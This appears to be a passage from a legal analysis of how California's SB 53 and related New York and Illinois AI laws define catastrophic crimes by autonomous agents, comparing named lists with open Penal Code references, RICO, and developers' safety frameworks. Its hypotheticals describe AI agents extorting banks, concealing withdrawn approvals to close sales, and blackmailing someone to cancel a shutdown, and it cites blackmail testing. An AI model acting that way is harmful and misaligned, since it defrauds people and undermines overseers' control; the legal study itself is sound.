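The table shows the problem with reading the copied words as the names of local crimes. New York has no general crime called theft, and Illinois's closest crimes to extortion are intimidation and a form of theft. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1969 that Illinois didn't call any specific act extortion. If courts in those states looked only for a local crime with the same name, some words on the list would cover no conduct there.

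*Nardello* suggests a better method. A New York court could ask what "theft" and "extortion" ordinarily mean, then accept any local crime that covers the conduct, whatever its title. Larceny would then count as theft, and larceny by extortion as extortion. Coercion is harder because New York has deliberately made it a separate crime, and a developer could say that the New York Legislature would have named coercion if it had wanted to include it.

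In Illinois, the same method would let a court treat a gas attack on sleeping people as assault, because most people would call it that and aggravated battery is at least as serious as the assault the law names. A court could less easily treat intimidation as extortion when the victim refuses to give in, because extortion ordinarily involves getting something.

Courts generally presume that a legislature that copies another state's statute adopts the meaning that state's courts had already given it. That presumption gives New York and Illinois judges little help, because no California court has interpreted SB 53's list. It would be a stretch to say that when the two legislatures copied the word "assault" from SB 53, they also adopted California's cases on the crime, some of which are more than a century old.

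In Illinois, however, a change to the theft wording suggests that legislators had their own criminal code in mind, at least for that crime. The earlier text of the bill repeats California's phrase "theft by false pretense", while the enacted law uses "theft by deception". Illinois's criminal code also uses the word "deception" for obtaining property by deceit.

The difference between Illinois and California law could change the result. Suppose an agent sells a hospital chain $1.1 billion of ventilators and says, correctly, that a regulator has approved them. The regulator then withdraws approval, the agent learns of it and keeps quiet, and the chain pays. Illinois's definition of deception includes failing to correct a false impression that the offender created or confirmed. The better argument is that this covers the agent's silence, because the impression had become false by the time the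 chain paid, though a developer could argue that it was true when the agent created it. In California, the agent's silence might not count as false pretense unless it had a duty to speak up, because false pretense usually involves a false statement.

A company subject to all three laws is safest if it assesses conduct that meets any plausible definition. This is more work but creates no conflict, since no state forbids a company from assessing more than it has to. SB 53 also gives some protection to a company that chooses a narrower reading and explains it. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

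### Conduct that is lawful where it happens

If SB 53's crimes are defined by California law, conduct could count even if it is legal in the country where it takes place. For example, an AI agent might collect $1.2 billion from a bank by threatening to publish embarrassing emails, in a country that punishes threats of violence but not threats to reveal a true secret. This would be legal there, but it is extortion under California's definitions and almost certainly under the generic meaning of the word.

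Applying California's criminal law to conduct abroad requires the developer to assess and disclose the risk, and it places no duty on the agent's user in the other country. The developer could still fairly complain that California is applying its morals abroad. However, the local-law reading would let a developer leave a capability out of its assessment because one country tolerates the conduct, even though the same model could do the same thing in Los Angeles the next day.

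Other cases are easier because the definitions of the crimes take legal authority into account. Suppose a foreign tax agency lets an AI agent seize unpaid taxes without a person checking each seizure, and the agent lawfully takes $1.2 billion from a company's accounts. Theft requires an intent to take property that one has no right to, and in California an honest belief in a right to the property is a defense even if the belief is mistaken. The lawful seizure is therefore not theft under any of the three readings.

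A foreign army's use of an AI weapon works the same way. If the weapon kills 60 enemy soldiers without human supervision, and a human soldier doing the same would have complied with the laws of war, the killings aren't murder, because murder is an unlawful killing. If the weapon knowingly attacks a hospital full of civilians, the conduct could be murder under any of the definitions, even if the foreign government has declared the attack legal.

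SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" but doesn't mention foreign governments. This implies that lawful activity by foreign governments can count under the parts of SB 53 that don't require one of the four named crimes. For example, an agent working for a foreign ministry can carry out a cyberattack or evade its user's control without committing any of those crimes. The missing exclusion makes little difference for the named crimes, because conduct that lacks an element of a crime doesn't count as that crime anyway.

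## A named list or an open reference: what each does for developers, regulators and courts

In the cases so far, SB 1047's open reference has usually covered more than SB 53's named list. But the wording also affects what a developer can test before release, what the attorney general can prove and how much a court has to work out. A short list does better on some of these points, so broader coverage alone doesn't make the open reference the better way to write such a law.

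### What a named list does well

A developer has to decide what to test before it knows what its model will do. With four named crimes, it can turn each into a test, such as whether the agent makes threats to get something, lies to get money, or goes ahead when it knows that people could die. Anthropic's blackmail scenario and Andon Labs' simulated shops already work roughly this way. The Penal Code has many hundreds of crimes, and no company will build a test for each.

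Employees also need to know which crimes count. SB 53 protects staff who assess safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk". Someone who finds that a model keeps extorting people in tests can see that extortion is on the list. If a colleague finds that a model burns down simulated buildings for the insurance money, she would have to argue that the fires could amount to murder or that the model was evading control, because arson isn't listed. Otherwise she would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report suspected violations of the law.

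A named list also helps the attorney general. If a company's published safety framework never mentions extortion, he can point to the word in the statute and ask why. Under an open reference, he would first have to pick a crime from the Penal Code and then argue that the company should have considered it.

The industry also values a list that other states can copy unchanged. At an Illinois hearing in April 2026, a representative of TechNet, a technology trade group, warned about a patchwork of state laws (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*). Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (WTOP News, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Courts in the three states may interpret the copied words differently, but companies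 have one text to work from.

The harm threshold already screens out petty crimes, which answers another argument that supporters of a list can also make, that an open reference includes misdemeanors. An agent that commits a petty offense and does little damage falls far below SB 1047's $500 million threshold, and if a petty offense kills dozens of people, its classification as a misdemeanor hardly matters.

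Suppose an agent that collects debts decides that a city's emergency dispatch center owes its user money, and calls the center's 911 line thousands of times in one night. Fifty-five people having heart attacks can't get through and die. Calling 911 with intent to annoy or harass someone is a misdemeanor under section 653x of the Penal Code, and repeated, unreasonable calls are enough to prove the intent. SB 1047's open reference would therefore cover these deaths, even though the crime is very minor. SB 53's list would cover them only if the agent knew it was endangering lives, which would make the deaths murder, or if a court treated the flood of calls as a "cyberattack".

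The threshold doesn't answer the complaint about testing, because a developer can't know in advance which small offenses might grow into disasters. But a sensible developer would start with ways its model could kill dozens of people or destroy $500 million of property, rather than with the Penal Code, and then ask whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. If the model acted deliberately or recklessly, the answer would nearly always be yes. An open reference is therefore easier to apply than the length of the Penal Code suggests.

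### What an open reference does well

The main argument for an open reference is that drafters are bad at guessing which crimes will matter. SB 53's list leaves out the careless killings, fires and sabotage described in earlier sections. Its drafters had almost no cases to test it against in 2025. An open reference requires less foresight because the Penal Code already covers harms that legislators have identified over generations.

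An open reference also includes later changes to the code. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the California Supreme Court held that a statute that refers to a specific provision normally adopts it as it stood at the time, while a statute that refers to a general body of law adopts later changes too. "A crime specified in the Penal Code" looks like the second kind of reference. California made online impersonation a separate crime in 2011 and added a ransomware clause to its extortion chapter in 2017. An open reference written in 2010 would have included both without amendment.

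Updating with the Penal Code can also weaken an AI law. Legislators change the code because of prison crowding, sentencing fairness or shoplifting, and voters can change it by ballot measure, but few of them will be thinking about AI agents. If they repealed an old offense that happened to cover a kind of AI sabotage, they would leave a gap in the AI law, perhaps without anyone noticing. SB 53 could have a similar problem, because a court that defines its four crimes by California law may have to decide whether a later change to the definition of murder or extortion applies.

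Advocates of the open reference can also say that it leads to fewer disputes over which crimes count. Under SB 53, a lawyer can dispute whether "extortion" includes a failed threat or "theft" includes embezzlement. These disputes mostly disappear under SB 1047, because conduct that isn't one crime in the Penal Code is usually another.

SB 1047 had its own labeling problem, because it didn't define "intent". California courts distinguish specific intent, which is a further purpose such as keeping stolen goods, from general intent, which is only the intent to do the act. Assault is a general-intent crime. If "intent" in SB 1047 meant specific intent, assault and battery would not have counted, an absurd result in a bill about mass casualties. If it included general intent, as a court would probably have held, the mental-state test would have excluded little besides accidents and ordinary carelessness.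 A developer would have wanted to know which meaning applied.

### RICO's list of crimes

Federal law has used a named list of crimes for more than 50 years. The Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), passed in 1970 to fight organized crime, punishes people who run an enterprise through a "pattern of racketeering activity". Racketeering activity means committing any of the crimes on the law's list, which are called predicate crimes.

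The first part of the list resembles SB 53's. It names general types of crime, including murder, arson, robbery and extortion, and counts them if they are chargeable as serious crimes under state law. The rest consists mostly of specific federal offenses. Congress has added to it repeatedly, including money laundering in 1986, human trafficking in 2003 and theft of trade secrets in 2016, but in 1995 it stopped private plaintiffs from basing RICO suits on securities fraud.

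Congress created the main federal trafficking offenses in 2000 and added them to the list three years later, but it made stealing trade secrets a federal crime in 1996 and took almost 20 years to list it. President Obama's administration asked Congress in 2011 and again in 2015 to add computer fraud. Congress didn't, so hacking counts only in the few forms that appear on a separate list of terrorism crimes.

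Congress has a strong interest in organized crime, yet it took two decades to add trade secrets to RICO's list, so a list of crimes for AI could lag badly too. The problem is probably worse for SB 53, because RICO's list has always included mail fraud and wire fraud. These cover almost any dishonest scheme that uses the mail, a phone or the internet, so a prosecutor who finds no better match can often use one of them. SB 53's nearest substitutes, "cyberattack" and "evading the control", don't cover an agent that carelessly kills people while staying within its permissions. The Justice Department also uses RICO and asks for additions to its list, while nobody yet has the same steady interest in SB 53's list.

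RICO's list of crimes hasn't prevented arguments about labels either. In 1986 the National Organization for Women sued anti-abortion protesters under RICO, alleging that they had committed extortion by blocking clinics. In *Scheidler v. National Organization for Women* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that they hadn't, because they had interfered with the clinics' property but had not obtained it. The Court held that any state extortion offense used under RICO must also involve obtaining property. The litigation went on until 2006, when the Supreme Court ruled in the case for the third time. A developer whose agent had blackmailed someone into canceling a shutdown would certainly cite *Scheidler*, though a California court interpreting SB 53 wouldn't have to follow it.

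RICO defendants face long prison terms, so they have more reason to dispute each word of the statute than a company facing a $1 million civil penalty. Decades of litigation over SB 53's four crimes are therefore unlikely. The late additions to RICO's list are a better guide to how SB 53 will age, because they were late for an ordinary reason, that legislatures are slow, and SB 53 also relies on a legislature to update its list.

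### The clause struck down in *Johnson*

The Armed Career Criminal Act, which the Supreme Court interpreted in *Taylor*, sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for repeat offenders with guns. Violent felonies are one kind of prior conviction that counts. The Act's definition of a violent felony named burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". This addition, known as the residual clause, was meant to cover crimes the list did not name.

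Courts could not consistently apply the residual clause of the federal Armed Career Criminal Act, which added other crimes posing a serious risk of injury to the Act's named violent felonies. Between 2007 and 2011 the Supreme Court decided four cases on whether particular crimes qualified, including drunk driving and fleeing from police in a car, and used a somewhat different test each time. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), prosecutors argued that possessing a sawed-off shotgun was a violent felony, and the Court struck down the clause as unconstitutionally vague. Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime, estimate how dangerous that was, and decide whether it was dangerous enough, with only four dissimilar crimes to compare it to. The named crimes stayed in force. A year later the Court made the ruling retroactive, which allowed many prisoners to seek shorter sentences.

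SB 1047's open reference is very different from the residual clause in *Johnson*, so that case doesn't prove that lists outlast open wording. The reference sends a judge to a published code where every crime has elements, and the judge applies those elements to what an agent actually did. The residual clause was a problem because it made judges ask how risky a crime is in the abstract. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct.

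SB 1047's catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity" is closer to the clause the Court struck down, because both require a judge to compare unlike things with a short list of examples. Critics worried that officials could stretch it to cover harms such as misinformation. Even so, a challenge might have failed, because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil regulation of businesses than in criminal sentencing, and because the catch-all would have applied to actual or foreseeable harms, not imagined typical ones.

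The named crimes in the Armed Career Criminal Act have survived, but the Supreme Court has returned to the meaning of one of them, "burglary," at least six times since 1990. In *Descamps v. United States* (2013), it held that California burglary convictions don't count because the state's statute doesn't require an unlawful entry and so covers a shoplifter who walks in through an open door.

Most of that litigation came from *Taylor*'s method of comparing statutes, which a California court wouldn't need for SB 53. Still, the history shows that a lot can depend on a crime's name when a statute doesn't define the crime.

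### A liability shield in Illinois

A broad definition helps the public when it triggers a developer's duties, but it helps the developer when it triggers immunity. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, used its definition to trigger immunity. Cutinello describes the bill as an OpenAI initiative.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), provided that a developer "shall not be held liable" for critical harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It included harm on that scale caused by a model acting with no meaningful human intervention, if the same conduct by a human would be "a criminal offense that requires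 intent, recklessness, or negligence".

SB 3444's definition closely resembles the one in New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in June 2025, so the drafters probably adapted it from there. They broadened it by dropping the reference to a particular penal code, which would bring in crimes from other statutes, such as price fixing, and by changing "gross negligence" to "negligence". Both edits expanded AI companies' protection under SB 3444, though they would have alarmed the companies in a law that imposed duties.

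The table covers the earlier example of a hospital network's AI agent that cuts off patients' oxygen. In this version, 120 patients die, which meets SB 3444's threshold, and the developer had published its documents and hadn't itself been reckless.

| What the agent did | SB 1047's open reference | SB 3444's open reference | SB 3444 with SB 53's list instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew patients could die and went ahead | Developer has duties | Developer immune | Developer immune |
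| Ignored the warnings with gross negligence | Developer has duties | Developer immune | Families can sue |
| Made an honest, reasonable mistake | No duties under this clause | Families can sue | Families can sue |

Even where the last column shows that families can sue, they would still have to prove that the developer was at fault. The second row shows the effect of the wording. More oddly, in the third row the developer is subject to ordinary liability when its model behaves innocently but not when the model commits a crime.

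The threshold could also favor developers whose models do more harm. A developer whose model carelessly injured 99 people could face lawsuits, while one whose model injured 100 might not. The parties would also have to switch arguments between California and Illinois. In California, a developer might argue that software can't have criminal intent, so the crime test isn't met, but in Illinois the same developer would need the court to find that its software had that intent.

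SB 3444 also treated a developer as compliant if it complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. A company that met SB 53's disclosure rules could have argued that it qualified. If that argument had succeeded, the company would have gained protection in Illinois for careless deaths that its California framework didn't have to consider.

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that an OpenAI spokesperson told Wired the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the state of mind behind a harm typically doesn't matter for highly dangerous activities, and that proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of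 Touro University objected that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement.

The bill never reached a vote. The Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22. The bill seems to have missed a deadline rather than been judged on its shield, since the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows the same step on the same day for a bill on AI safety disclosure. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed no later action in July. The current General Assembly ends in January 2027, and the bill will lapse then unless legislators revive it first.

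Illinois instead passed Senate Bill 315, which uses a named list to trigger disclosure duties and adds annual outside audits. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI said in a statement that states were "increasingly aligning around a common approach" (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Vows to Sign AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

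In the same spring, OpenAI backed a broad crime test for immunity and a narrow one for duties. Both positions suited developers, although there is no evidence that the company chose either because of its crime test. Whether a long or short list of crimes is the cautious choice in a new AI bill depends on what the definition triggers.

### What developers' frameworks cover

If the list gives developers notice, their published frameworks should reflect it. The large companies' frameworks from around the time SB 53 took effect contain little about the four crimes. Most of them began as voluntary policies written before the law existed. The table lists the kinds of risk each framework tracks.

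| Framework | Risks it tracks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (December 2025) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage by AI and loss of control |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and development; misalignment |
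| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Cybersecurity, including large-scale fraud and scams; chemical and biological weapons |

None of these categories is specifically for extortion, theft or assault by an AI acting alone. Meta's cybersecurity section comes closest because it includes widespread economic damage from automated scams, but it focuses on criminals who use a model rather than a model that cheats people on its own. Google's category of harmful manipulation is also mainly about misuse. Anthropic's sabotage category could include an agent that blackmails someone to avoid being shut down, but a sales agent that sends false invoices would fit it poorly.

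OpenAI's framework helps explain the omission. It reserves its main categories for severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is far above SB 53's threshold, so a billion-dollar invoice fraud counts as a catastrophe under California law but falls well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Another criterion in the framework is whether a harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy, and a fraud whose victims can get their money back might not meet it. In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion as a tracked category and said it would handle the problem through other policies.

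Developers test for some of this conduct, as Anthropic does with its blackmail scenario. Such tests measure how a model behaves, and a bad result doesn't automatically trigger the safeguards that a framework attaches to a capability such as dangerous cyber skills. SB 53 lets a company put its required summaries in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model. A blackmail result there could help meet the duty to summarize risk assessments, but only if the company assessed whether the behavior could cause harm on the scale SB 53 covers.

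It is uncertain whether a framework that leaves out the four named crimes breaks the law. A framework has to cover catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that one without these crimes isn't a "compliant document". The company would reply that it judged a billion-dollar extortion by AI too unlikely to be a material risk. It could add that, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the law only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess such risks.

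That reply would be stronger if the company had written the judgment down. The public may not see all of its reasoning, because companies can redact published frameworks for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and they send their summaries of internal-use risks to the state confidentially. So a missing category doesn't prove that a company has never considered the crime.

SB 53's penalties also give companies a reason to keep their frameworks short. The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so he can enforce each test the framework promises. In the online discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a commenter worried that the ban on misleading statements would discourage companies from talking about catastrophic risk at all. The post's author answered that the law requires companies to publish summaries of their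 frameworks and assessments, which limits how much they can avoid saying. That requirement does limit how far companies can avoid the subject of catastrophic risk as a whole, but a company can still write at length about biological weapons and hacking without mentioning theft.

SB 53's named list makes it easy to spot a framework that leaves the crimes out, because anyone can search it for four words. But the list hasn't made companies write about those crimes. Enforcement may matter more than wording, and Attorney General Bonta's suit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on laws other than SB 53.

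### Who can change the list

No California agency can add a crime to SB 53, and the Department of Technology's yearly review is limited to which models and companies the law covers. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

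SB 1047's drafters had also considered letting an agency update the definition of a covered model, but not the kinds of harm. Leaving the choice of crimes to elected legislators is defensible, since that choice determines what companies must worry about. It also means that the list will change only when both houses and the governor agree to change it. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. New York and Illinois would then have to amend their own lists separately to keep the common wording.

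A company can add autonomous theft or extortion to its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.
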